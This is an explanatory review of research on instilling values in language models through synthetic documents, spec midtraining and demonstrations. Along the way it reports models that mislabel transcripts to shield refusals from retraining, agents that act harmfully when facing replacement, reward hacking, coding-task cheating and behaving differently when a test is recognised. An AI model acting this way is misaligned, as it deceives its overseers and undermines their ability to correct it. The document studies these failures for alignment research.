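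Cho and colleagues trained half of their models on documents that each included an explicit block of deliberation, and the other half on the same documents without that block, which removed some of the reasoning. Including the block had little or no lasting effect on any test, but immediately after training it made models more likely to choose a compliant but ethically worse option when values conflicted.

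This is the most direct evidence against the claim that reasons matter most, but it is not decisive. The shorter documents could still explain the constitution's values in their main text. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have specified the deliberation precisely enough to teach the models anything different. And an extra passage of reasoning in a document may have less effect than an explanation in a chat, where the explanation leads directly to the assistant's decision.

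### Beyond the original tests

Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with small and medium-sized Claude models, and they warn that other developers might get different results. Anthropic has applied the methods to every Claude model since Opus 4.5 and seen improvements, but has not systematically studied how they work at larger scales. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* offers some support from another company. Fine-tuning improved its model on all the alignment tests, and document training improved it on most of them.

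*From 8B to frontier*, an outside study of 22 models, found that Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 took the harmful action in 0–1% of runs of the original tests, even when their instructions said no human would review their actions. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 did equally well, so a near-perfect score is not in itself evidence for Anthropic's approach, although OpenAI may have used similar methods.

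Kutasov and colleagues also caution that their tests cover only a limited range of situations. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, searched for new failures. In one experiment, a model had to judge whether another AI had followed its operator's instructions. The other AI had refused on ethical grounds, for example because the work would support mass surveillance, so the correct label was "non-compliant". The researchers told the judge that Anthropic would use transcripts with this label to discourage similar behaviour in future models.

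Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of cases. When the researchers said instead that transcripts labelled "compliant" would be used in this way, the figure fell to 3.3% for the same transcripts. In their reasoning, several Claude models wrote that there had been a refusal, but that an honest label would train away good behaviour. Even with an explicit option to decline, Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 16.7% of cases.

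Part of the problem was an ambiguous question. When a stricter definition specified that an ethical refusal counted as non-compliance, Opus 4.8 answered correctly 92.2% of the time. Lynch and colleagues had also chosen refusals that Claude models were likely to approve of, so the much lower error rates of other companies' models do not prove that those models are more honest in general. The experiment does not show whether training on reasons caused the mislabelling. But a model that has learned to reason about ethics can use that reasoning to justify a false answer, so a developer who trains on reasons still has to check how the model uses them.

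## Teaching the principle in documents before showing demonstrations

Explanations can also come before the demonstrations instead of inside them, as they do when Anthropic trains a model on documents about its constitution. Li and colleagues studied this approach, which they call model spec midtraining. They train a model on synthetic documents about its model spec, then fine-tune it on demonstrations that follow the spec. The documents teach the model what it should do and why, and the demonstrations train it to act that way. If this works, the demonstrations don't have to rule out every other rule the model could learn, because the documents have already inclined it toward the intended one.

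### One set of chats, two values

In the simplest experiment, the demonstrations are chats in which an assistant states preferences about cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. The assistant might value things that are affordable and easy to find, or favour American products, or just like those cheeses. We could not tell which explanation is right from more chats of the same kind.

Li and colleagues wrote two model specs. One explained a set of cheese preferences by affordability, and the other explained the same preferences by support for America. They generated documents from each spec and trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each set. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same chats about cheese.

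The two models learned different values. The one trained on the affordability documents preferred more affordable items in areas unrelated to cheese, such as art, transport and fashion. The one trained on the America documents took more pro-America positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese chats showed these values less strongly.

The chats were identical, so they can't have determined which value each model learned. When demonstrations fit several principles, the model's earlier training can determine which one it learns, and this experiment shows that a developer can sometimes control the outcome.

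The documents left the models little to work out. Li and colleagues published the 6,400 documents in the pro-America set, which include a review of Monterey Jack, a podcast transcript and a newsletter for cheese importers. The documents describe an assistant, Llama, and explain that it judges cheese by whether it represents American identity and supports American industry. The medical developer would similarly write documents about an assistant that admits both gaps in the evidence and its own failures, and would attribute both to the same value.

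The documents might also have shifted the models' values by themselves, whatever chats came next. To show that they changed what the model learned from the chats, the two stages together must have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Baines and colleagues express this as an interaction, where T measures how strongly a model expresses the value:

interaction = T(documents and chats) − T(chats only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

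Suppose a model chooses the pro-America answer in 0.40 of cases with neither kind of training, 0.45 with the chats only, 0.55 with the documents only and 0.70 with both. The chats alone add 0.05 and the documents alone add 0.15. Adding both effects to the baseline would give 0.60, so the interaction is 0.10.

Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment with six models and both values. Of the 12 interactions, six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. Llama had an interaction of 0.16 for America but −0.04 for affordability, while Mistral Nemo had 0.01 for America and 0.20 for affordability. The researchers trained each version only once and lacked some of the original data and scoring code, so some failures may come from differences in method. Still, a developer can't count on documents to control what a new model learns from ambiguous chats.

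### From single questions to agents

For a more realistic test, Li and colleagues wrote a spec about how an AI should regard its own replacement. The spec explains how fear of termination can distort judgment, and why an AI with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that good ends justify harmful means. It also uses Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage equanimity. The demonstrations were chats with a single question and answer, but the researchers tested the models as email agents that faced replacement.

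The table shows misalignment rates from the original study and from Baines and colleagues' retest of the released models. For both trained versions, the demonstrations include written reasoning.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, original | Qwen2.5-32B, retested | Qwen3-32B, original | Qwen3-32B, retested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 68% | 67% | 54% | 51% |
| Demonstrations only | 48% | 48% | 14% | 14% |
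| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 3% | 7% | 11% |

Baines and colleagues also repeated the fine-tuning on demonstrations, starting from the released Qwen2.5 model that had trained only on the documents. Their model misbehaved in 6% of runs. These results are therefore more reliable than those of the cheese experiment, although Baines and colleagues did not repeat the training on documents.

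Documents alone did much worse than the combination. But documents followed by demonstrations without written reasoning did better on both models than demonstrations with reasoning and no documents. This could help developers who want to avoid training directly on a model's reasoning, so that the reasoning remains a reliable guide to what the model is doing.

Li and colleagues then varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000 and kept the documents fixed at 41 million tokens. The models trained on the documents did better at every number of demonstrations. On Qwen2.5, they needed about 40 times fewer demonstrations to reach a similar misalignment rate. On Qwen3, they needed about 60 times fewer without written reasoning and 10 times fewer with it.

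A 40-fold reduction means that 2,000 demonstrations can replace 80,000. If each demonstration had 500 tokens, the 78,000 no longer needed would contain 39 million tokens, nearly as many as the documents. The method may therefore save little training text overall, but it could still help a developer who finds good demonstrations harder to produce than documents.

With the largest sets of demonstrations that included reasoning, Qwen3 did nearly as well without the documents as with them. Both versions had misalignment rates close to zero, so the test could not show whether the documents added anything. Li and colleagues accept that the advantage of documents may not last when a developer trains heavily on reasoning. They ran this comparison only once at each size.

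### Rules, explanations and subrules

Developers disagree about how much a spec should explain. Explaining why a rule exists may help a model handle situations the rule does not mention, but the explanation may also be too vague to constrain the model. To compare these approaches, Li and colleagues wrote three specs with the same five rules. The bare spec stated only the rules, the explained spec added the values and motivations behind them, and the detailed spec divided them into many subrules. The explained and detailed specs were equally long, and the researchers trained models on the same amount of text for all three.

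Explanations and subrules both lowered the misalignment rate and reduced policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety policies to justify a harmful action. On Qwen2.5, the misuse rate was 20% with the bare spec, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. On Qwen3, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%.

The explained and detailed specs had to be equally long because extra text can help for reasons unrelated to its meaning. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) found this in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*. They trained a small model on maths answers with the final result in a box, then tested whether it would box answers to other questions. It did so 10.3% of the time after training on the examples alone, and 94.5% when a sentence stating the policy came before each example answer. But a neutral sentence saying that the question came from a larger set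 of problems also raised the rate, to 62.5%, which the researchers could not explain.

Explanations made little difference in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, which compares three constitutions for gpt-oss-20b. All three contain the same five rules. One gives no reasons for them, one says only that the constitution assigns them, and one gives value-based reasons, deriving the other four rules from the rule to favour America. The researchers trained a version of the model on each constitution, then used reinforcement learning to reward answers to harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. All three versions learned to give such answers at similar rates. In 92% of these cases, the model first argued that its rules did not apply, and the version with value-based reasons did this about as often as the others.

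The two studies may disagree because they used different kinds of reasons. In the America-based constitution, the model avoids harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust. That gives the model a motive to follow the rule but little help in deciding what counts as harm. In Li and colleagues' spec, each rule followed from the explanation given for it. In the medical case, "users act on what you tell them" would be a reason to admit both that evidence is weak and that code has failed, whereas "our company values its reputation" might be a reason to hide the failure.

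The difference in training may also be a cause. Li and colleagues didn't reward their models for breaking the rules, and a direct reward may outweigh the effect of any explanation. *It's Just a Small Weapon* also reports only one run of the initial training for each constitution, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

### Rules that appear only in the documents

Documents would be especially useful if they taught behaviour that the demonstrations never show. Baines and colleagues tested this with the charter for assigning crews to trading runs. Seven of its clauses can decide which crew to choose, but the demonstrations, which all followed the charter, involved only five. The models learned those five from the demonstrations with or without the documents. On the other two, GLM-4.5-Air complied 53% of the time with the documents and 19% without them. For Gemma 3 27B, the rates were 37%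 and 26%.

Some of that improvement came from worked examples in the documents. When the researchers replaced the examples of the two clauses with general descriptions of the same length, the improvement shrank in both models. Because documents can contain demonstrations of their own, a developer should test them without the examples before crediting the improvement to the explanations.

Demonstrations can make a model less likely to follow rules they leave out. Baines and colleagues invented a programming language, Python 4, in which every line ends with two semicolons. The documents explained eight unusual rules, but the demonstrations used only four. As fine-tuning continued, the models followed those four more often and the other four less. In the largest model, use of the undemonstrated rules fell from 41% to 11% when training included 40 million tokens of documents. The demonstrations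 may have taught it to write ordinary Python with only four changes, which was also consistent with all of them.

These tests are harder than the cheese experiment in one respect. Someone who values affordability can apply that value to clothes without further instruction, but nobody could infer a rule about a crew's registry rank from a rule about its skill. Candour is more like affordability, but the developer would still be wise to include a few demonstrations of admitting that code failed, rather than rely on documents alone to extend the candour shown in the medical chats to software.

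### Documents without matching demonstrations

The documents in OpenAI's study, which compared stories of aligned and misaligned AIs, came from an earlier experiment. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and tested them on questions that describe a high-stakes situation and offer an aligned and a misaligned action. When the researchers added documents about AIs that choose the aligned action, which made up about 1% of the training text, the rate of misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9%. On questions for which they had written no matching documents, it fell from 40% to 6%.

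The effect also persisted after further training on chats and on pairs of better and worse answers. When the prompt described a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model trained on the documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained without them. Tice and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, and their models were too weak for realistic tests with tools.

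OpenAI addressed both gaps by training a more capable model on the documents and then on reasoning about mathematics and code. The version trained on aligned documents still did better on Tice and colleagues' questions than the one trained on misaligned documents, but by a smaller margin.

The two versions did about equally well on most of the seven chat tests. Apart from blackmail, the only clear difference was on a test of sustained concern for human well-being, where the version with misaligned documents did better. The tests with tools showed no consistent pattern. The version with aligned documents behaved best on tests of collusion between agents and log falsification, but worst on a test of checking long documents. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code improved scores on every chat test except blackmail, and had a larger effect than the documents.

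The two studies agree on the test they share. They suggest that documents affect a model's choices in situations like those the documents describe, but not necessarily in less similar ones. Tice and colleagues' questions test similar situations, because their documents also describe AIs choosing between aligned and misaligned actions.

Li and colleagues' documents helped with a distant test, but only when combined with demonstrations of the same spec. OpenAI used no such demonstrations, so its study shows the limits of one set of documents used alone, not of the combination that worked best for Li and colleagues.

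### Why effects last or fade

The clearest case of fading comes from Brazilek and Tidmarsh's *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026). They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,500 documents that associate AI assistants with compassion for animals, and another on a similar number of chats in which an assistant gives compassionate answers. They then fine-tuned both copies on ordinary chats unrelated to animals. Another model graded both copies' answers to 26 questions about animal welfare, and the table gives the scores.

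| Unrelated chats afterwards | Trained on documents | Trained on compassionate chats |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The large initial difference does not prove that documents teach values better than chats, because the document-trained model was trained on 27 times as many relevant tokens (about 5.12 million versus 0.19 million). Greater variety evidently doesn't explain the documents' advantage either, since they were more alike than the chats by the researchers' measure. They covered many fields but repeated key phrases by design.

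The documents may still have had some effect despite the final tie. Their advantage disappeared partly because the chat-trained model improved by 11 points during the unrelated training. It may have improved because the new chats had a different structure from the compassionate ones. In another experiment, a model trained on animal-welfare documents showed more compassion towards people than one trained on documents about urban density, and this difference remained after further chat training.

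Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect that the order of training explains the fading, since they gave the documents to a model that had already learned to chat, whereas Tice and colleagues trained from scratch. But order can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, one of the models in Li and colleagues' agentic experiment, had also learned to chat before it saw the documents. The demonstrations that followed may have made the difference by giving it practice in acting on the spec.

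de la Fuente and Conmy tested how well such a combination lasts. They took two of the Qwen3 models that Li and colleagues had released and trained them further on ordinary questions that Qwen3 itself had answered. At its worst point, the model trained only on demonstrations lost 88% of its improvement on the agentic tests, while the model that had also trained on documents lost 39%. Each figure comes from a single run, but the difference suggests that documents can slow the fading without preventing it.

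Some of that later training may be necessary. The demonstrations lowered Qwen3's accuracy on difficult science questions, apparently because Claude wrote them in a style unlike Qwen3's own. Training on Qwen3's own answers afterwards restored the accuracy but weakened the good behaviour. When de la Fuente and Conmy mixed those answers with the demonstrations from the start, the model recovered most of its accuracy and kept the behaviour.

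Later training does more damage when it contradicts the documents. Baines and colleagues replaced some of the demonstrations in the agentic experiment with opposite ones. Replacing 2% raised Qwen2.5's misalignment rate from 6% to 31% when the model had been trained on the documents, compared with 65% when it had not. Replacing 20% returned the model trained on documents to 67%, its rate before any of this training. Qwen3 changed more gradually and did not return to its original rate until 80% of the demonstrations were opposite. This may help explain why the benefit of Anthropic's constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning that rewarded similar conduct.

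The damage is sometimes limited to part of what the model has learned. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, rewards for cheating on coding tasks taught the models to cheat on those tasks despite their constitution, but they still cheated about half as often as the original model on simple text tasks that also invited cheating. It is harder to explain why the models mostly kept their preference for American cheese but often lost their broader preference for America, even when the later training didn't oppose it.

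*Shallow Beliefs* proposes that documents can create a new association but struggle to override an old one. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws in training tasks. The model then expressed this view even when challenged. But after it learned to hack, it became more misaligned than a model trained without the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. Other documents linked reward hacking to particular ethical stances that the model had not previously associated with it. Models trained on those documents adopted the stances once they learned to hack.

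This proposal fits the cheese experiment, because a model probably does not already strongly associate an assistant's preference for cream cheese over Brie with any one reason. It does not obviously explain the animal study, since ordinary chats do not contradict compassion. It is also hard to make predictions from the proposal without measuring how strong an existing association is.

For the medical developer, the difficulty may depend on what the model learned from earlier coding tasks. If those tasks rewarded confident reports of success, the documents would have to override that habit, and the model might praise candour while still hiding crashes. The developer could measure how often the model reports failures before training on the documents, after the demonstrations, and after any later training. Comparing the rate at each point with that of a model trained without the documents would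 show how much they helped and how long the benefit lasted.

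## Unintended patterns in varied data, and principles applied too widely

Training data can contain accidental repetition as well as deliberate repetition, like the key phrases in the documents about compassion for animals. A developer who checks examples one at a time may never notice the accidental kind. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had this problem several times in 2026 while training Gemini 3 Flash to have a set of good traits.

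### Two routes to a trait

The team generated two kinds of training data from a traits document, a short list of the qualities it wanted the model to have. The first was documents, including Reddit threads, emails and research papers, that describe a world in which Gemini already has the traits. This adapts Li and colleagues' method of teaching a spec through documents before showing the model demonstrations. The second was chats in which the assistant shows the traits without exaggerating them.

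Gemini 3.1 Pro, another of the company's models, wrote the chats from one trait at a time, in steps much like those Anthropic used for its advice data. The team found it useful to have a model answer a draft of the user's message without any instructions about the trait. If platitudes were enough to answer the draft, they could change it so that a good answer had to address the details. Finally, filters removed unrealistic chats and messages that were too similar to each other.

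The resulting chats were single exchanges, mostly advice about difficult situations. The four tests each differ from them in at least one way:

| Test | What the model should do | Main differences from the training chats |
|---|---|---|
| Delusion validation | Act as a therapist without confirming a client's delusions | Many turns, with delusions that escalate |
| Constraint violation | Pursue a goal without breaking the rules | Tools, and strong pressure to perform |
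| Agentic misalignment | Work as an email agent without doing harm | Many turns, tools, and a threat to the model's goal or autonomy |
| Audit | Keep to a trait for five turns | An auditor model that adapts its pressure |

Before each turn of the audit, the auditor decides whether to press harder, ease off or change tactics.

Training on chats improved results on all four tests, by amounts the team describes as mild to significant. Training on documents improved results on most of them and often added to the benefit of the chats. General chat quality and coding ability stayed about the same. The team also tried training on a good and a bad answer to each message, which sometimes worked slightly better but was harder to keep stable.

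For many weeks, the documents gave the team no benefit and often severely damaged the model's general abilities. The team suspects that it helped to start from a model that had not yet learned to chat, because the documents could not erase that skill. The damage also made the test results harder to interpret, because a model that can no longer use tools can look like one that refuses to misuse them. The team changed many other things and mostly did not test them separately, so its explanation of what finally made the documents work is tentative.

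Training on documents taught the model to state the traits much better than training on chats alone did. The team measured this with abstract questions, such as "What are three important values?", and scored each point in the answer from 0 to 2 by how well it matched the traits document. But the models learned to state the traits first, and the early models did not yet reliably act on them.

Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for safety, had a similar difficulty. Its *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* reports that models could answer direct questions about facts from their training documents but did not use those facts in later tasks. Writing documents closer in content to the task helped considerably. The medical developer could likewise write about an assistant that reports a failed test run, instead of one that is candid in general. This would probably make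 the model more candid about code, but the coding question would then be a weaker test of whether candour carries over from medicine.

### How "if X, then Y" becomes "always Y"

To teach one of the traits, "appropriate agency", Google DeepMind generated chats in which the user leaves out something important and the assistant asks about it. Each chat was reasonable by itself, but together they produced the model that asked for clarification even when given "What is 1+1?".

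The team's explanation is that too much data of the form "if X, then Y" teaches "always Y". Here X is an unclear request and Y is a clarifying question. Suppose there are 1,000 such chats. By the earlier elimination count, adding more of the same kind would never rule out "always ask". If the developer adds 50 clear questions with direct answers, "always ask" is wrong in 50 of 1,050 chats, or about 5%. With 500 clear questions instead, it is wrong in a third. The mouse that kept running to the corner of its maze suggests that a learner may still follow "always ask" when the rule is wrong only 5% of the time.

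*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason why a model might learn the unconditional rule first. The researchers examined 33 models fine-tuned on narrow subjects, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice, and compared each model's internal activity with the original model's on unrelated web text. The average difference over the first few words was enough to reveal the subject of the fine-tuning. When the researchers added this difference to the model's activity while it answered ordinary requests, the model produced text much like its fine-tuning data.

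They argue that when all the examples share a concept, a model can reduce its training error by representing that concept regardless of the input. To test this, they removed this constant representation from three small models. All three became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two became better at predicting unrelated text, as one would expect if the constant representation were a form of overfitting. The third had changed so much during fine-tuning that its result on unrelated text was hard to interpret. These experiments concern subject matter more than habits such as asking questions, but a model could take the same shortcut with a habit that every example shares.

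Mixing in ordinary data makes a model less likely to learn the shortcut. Minder and colleagues found that even one piece of ordinary web text for every ten training documents greatly reduced the traces. In one model, it also weakened learning of the facts the documents were meant to teach. Google DeepMind mixed its synthetic chats with the chat data it normally uses for fine-tuning. This worked better than training on the synthetic chats alone at the end, which was more likely to cause strange behaviour. Because the synthetic chats contained no tool calls, some models trained without the ordinary data became worse at using tools.

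In some experiments, Apollo Research instead left out the ordinary web text because it wanted its models to bring up the trained facts unprompted. A developer who wants a value to come up in every relevant situation has a similar reason to leave out ordinary data, but the model may then also apply the value where it does not belong.

### Contrast cases that look like the other examples

Adding ordinary data can still leave the model with a narrower mistake. Suppose the 1,000 synthetic chats about unclear requests are part of a set of 20,000, and the other 19,000 seldom call for a clarifying question. The rule "always ask" would be wrong for nearly 95% of the set. But "ask whenever the message is written like the synthetic ones" would be wrong for almost none of it, and a model that learned this rule would still ask for clarification when a clear request was written in that style.

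*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) shows that this kind of mistake happens in practice. Developers assemble fine-tuning data from many separate datasets, each of which teaches a particular behaviour and has its own phrasing and format. The whole collection is varied, but each behaviour appears with the format of its dataset, so a model can learn to choose its behaviour by the format.

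The researchers traced several such mistakes in Tülu 3, an open model with public training data. In about 250 of its training examples, the answer corrects a false assumption about an invention. In one, the question is when James Watt invented the airplane, and the answer is that he did not. After training, the model also produced the false answer that Benjamin Franklin did not invent the lightning rod. This error occurred even though the full fine-tuning set has some 940,000 examples.

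Murray and colleagues then trained new models with different numbers of false and true assumptions in this format. Removing false assumptions or adding true ones made the models less likely to reject true facts, and in every case they still rejected more than 90% of the false assumptions. This is good evidence for contrast cases, because the researchers changed the data directly and the models kept the behaviour the original examples had taught.

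Newer models make similar mistakes. When the researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5 "Is 5+8=13?", it answered that this was incorrect and then gave 5+8=13 as the correct answer. The model could evidently do the sum, so the form of the question must have triggered the denial. Such failures usually persisted when the researchers made small changes to the wording.

The best contrast cases for the medical chats would therefore match them in style, type of user and length, and differ only in the strength of the evidence. A question about a well-supported treatment would meet these conditions. If the contrast case were instead an arithmetic question from an old chat dataset, the model could still learn to express doubt whenever a message looks like the medical chats.

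Google DeepMind also suspects that a bare list of traits contributes to the problem, because a generator that has to show a trait will force it into conversations where it does not fit. The most effective version of the traits document explained how to weigh the traits against each other and when not to follow them. The team did not run a controlled comparison of the two versions.

### Finding patterns across a dataset

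A reviewer could approve every one of the chats about unclear requests and still miss the fact that the assistant always asks a question. The team therefore built a procedure that looks at many chats together. It has three steps:

1. *Scan.* A language model reads batches of chats and lists the patterns in structure, rhetoric or behaviour that recur within each batch.
2. *Cluster.* The procedure merges patterns that amount to the same thing and keeps only those that appeared in more than one scan.
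3. *Count.* A grader for each remaining pattern checks a larger sample and counts how many chats show it loosely and how many show it unmistakably.

In the medical chats, the procedure might find that 900 of the 1,000 answers admit doubt in the first sentence. The developer would then have to decide whether this pattern is a confound or the behaviour the chats are supposed to teach, because the count alone doesn't show which it is. The procedure may also miss things that are absent from every chat, such as tools.

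The team used the procedure to find out why a model was doing worse on the delusion test. Many of the training answers opened by validating the user's feelings, which could plausibly lead a model to accept the user's delusions. Another common opening was to agree or disagree directly with the user's premise. Each pattern appeared in more than 20% of the data. The team removed the chats with one pattern, retrained the model, and then did the same for the other.

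The first change reduced emotionally validating openings from 26% to 20% of the model's answers, and the second reduced direct openings from 52% to 41%. On the delusion score, both resulting models did about as well as the one trained on all the synthetic chats, and much better than one trained on none. The suspicion about emotional validation was reasonable but apparently wrong in this experiment.

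The result also means a safety score can stay the same while the style of the answers changes, so a developer who watches only the score would not know which habits the data had taught. Filtering removed only about a fifth of each habit. The rest may have come from the ordinary chat data or from milder examples that the filter missed. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports that filtering fine-tuning data often works surprisingly poorly for safety-related behaviour too.

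### Different topics, the same story

Generated data tends to have such patterns because the generator fills in whatever developers leave unspecified with its defaults, and it normally produces each example without access to the others. Developers usually specify the topic or trait, so those vary. Removing similar messages, as Google DeepMind did, does not solve this, because messages about quite different topics can lead to answers with the same structure.

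Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, asked the older model GPT-4o mini for 50 stories for each of 236 countries. The details varied by country, with fjords in Norway and olive trees in Palestine, but the plot seldom changed. Usually, a protagonist who lives in a small town, or has just returned to one, solves a minor problem by reviving a tradition and organising a community event. The 11,800 stories would have seemed very diverse to someone who checked only the settings, but most had the same moral.

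Newer models have similar habits. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models, each from a different developer, using simple requests such as "Write a story". About half the stories mentioned a lighthouse, and 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, including the names Elias, Mara and Elara. Elias appeared about 900 times as often as in a collection of contemporary novels.

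The researchers could look for the cause in one of the four models, OLMo 3, because its training data is public. Of the 78,958 stories it saw after its initial training, only 3,053 contained any of the 11 words. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that later training favoured these stories because they avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, but they did not retrain the model without those stories. If they are right, checking only the common patterns in the data is not enough, because a pattern in under 4% of the examples can dominate what a model writes. Similarly, Tülu 3 had only 220 training examples about its own identity, yet it learned from them to credit its developer with other companies' models too.

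Researchers disagree about how alike the outputs of language models are in general. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 answers to each open-ended question from each of 25 models, and found that different models often expressed the same ideas in different words. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that the earlier paper used answers to unrelated questions as its baseline, which makes any two answers to the same question look similar. Some of the effect remained under a stricter comparison.

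The critics also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more diverse. Stories may be harder to diversify. Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, found that stories by ten models resembled each other more than human stories did. Telling the models what to avoid, or making their choice of words more random, did not make the stories meaningfully more diverse.

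Training documents have the same problem. Apollo Research once found 439,000 occurrences of the name "Sarah Chen" in its synthetic data. It had some success with adding a list of things to avoid and randomly generated names to the prompt. A program can supply new names more easily than new plots. In Google DeepMind's early documents, a character would often criticise something Gemini had done and then realise it had been right. The team later told the generator to avoid this plot, along with vague corporate praise of the model.

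When documents repeat the same plot, a model can learn a different rule from the one intended. If every document about a candid assistant ends with a grateful user, they all fit the rule "admit a failure when people will appreciate it". The medical model might then not report a crashed program if it predicts that the user will be annoyed. To contradict that rule, the developer would need some documents in which the assistant is worse off for being candid and nobody thanks it.

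### Training on high-stakes decisions

A proposal on the forum LessWrong would widen the data in another way, by training models directly on decisions with very high stakes, including whether to evade human control, what to do with an opportunity to run the world, and how to reason about their own goals. Developers train models mostly on everyday tasks and hope that good behaviour carries over to decisions with much higher stakes. Under the proposal, they would also vary features that should not affect the decision, such as the length of the scenario and how much the model may reason before it acts.

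The argument includes an analogy with teaching a neural network to recognise forks. A network trained on forks with three and five prongs is more likely to get a fork with two or six wrong than one with four, because four falls within the range of its examples. A chatbot deciding whether to accept a shutdown may be in a situation much further from its training. Even according to the proposal, new scenarios could backfire if they conflict with the rest of the training. A model that learned to seek power in most tasks, but to deny doing so in a few, might eventually conclude that the denials were false.

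Existing results give the proposal some support. Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on realistic scenarios with conflicting interests, and it improved well beyond the trained domains, though only modestly on prompts from real use. Evidence from classifiers that flag misaligned outputs is less consistent. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* that training these classifiers on more kinds of failure helped them recognise some new kinds, such as hidden tool use, but made little difference for most new kinds.

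The main objection is that a model may recognise unusual scenarios as tests and learn to behave well only when a situation looks staged. That rule would fit every staged scenario, so adding more of them would not rule it out. Critics of the proposal cite Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training on scenarios like the blackmail test did not carry over well to less similar situations. The objection could explain this result, but so could the fact that those scenarios all shared one plot, which is the kind of narrowness the proposal is meant to correct.

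Models often recognise tests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found that in 0.018% of samples from real use, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that someone was testing its alignment. It did so in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from two groups of alignment tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

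This recognition can also affect behaviour. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which models misbehaved more once the researchers suppressed the models' awareness of being tested. But these findings all concern testing, and the objection is about training. Checking it would mean training one model on realistic scenarios and another on obviously staged ones, then comparing them in situations that neither could recognise as a test.

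More realistic scenarios may remove part of the problem. In the GPT-5.2 study, the model mentioned testing far less often in simulations of ordinary deployment than in the alignment tests, and at rates much closer to those in real use. Google DeepMind also checked its audits for realism at the start, to make the model less likely to suspect a test. However, developers can most easily imitate situations they have records of, and they have no records of a model deciding whether to take over the world. The highest-stakes scenarios are therefore likely to remain the least convincing.

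There is a similar dispute about training on documents. *Alignment pretraining could backfire* argues that capable models will recognise stories about well-behaved AIs as fabrications, since nothing else in the training text refers to them, and may come to distrust their developers. A reply cites a 2025 study in which the reliability of a document's source had little or no effect on how well document training worked. It adds that developers can tell the model that the stories are synthetic, and that this probably wouldn't make them less effective. That may change as models become better at judging what they read.

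The medical developer has an easier task because programs crash every day, so logs of real coding sessions could provide failures that do not look staged. The developer could also search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested before trusting its admissions.
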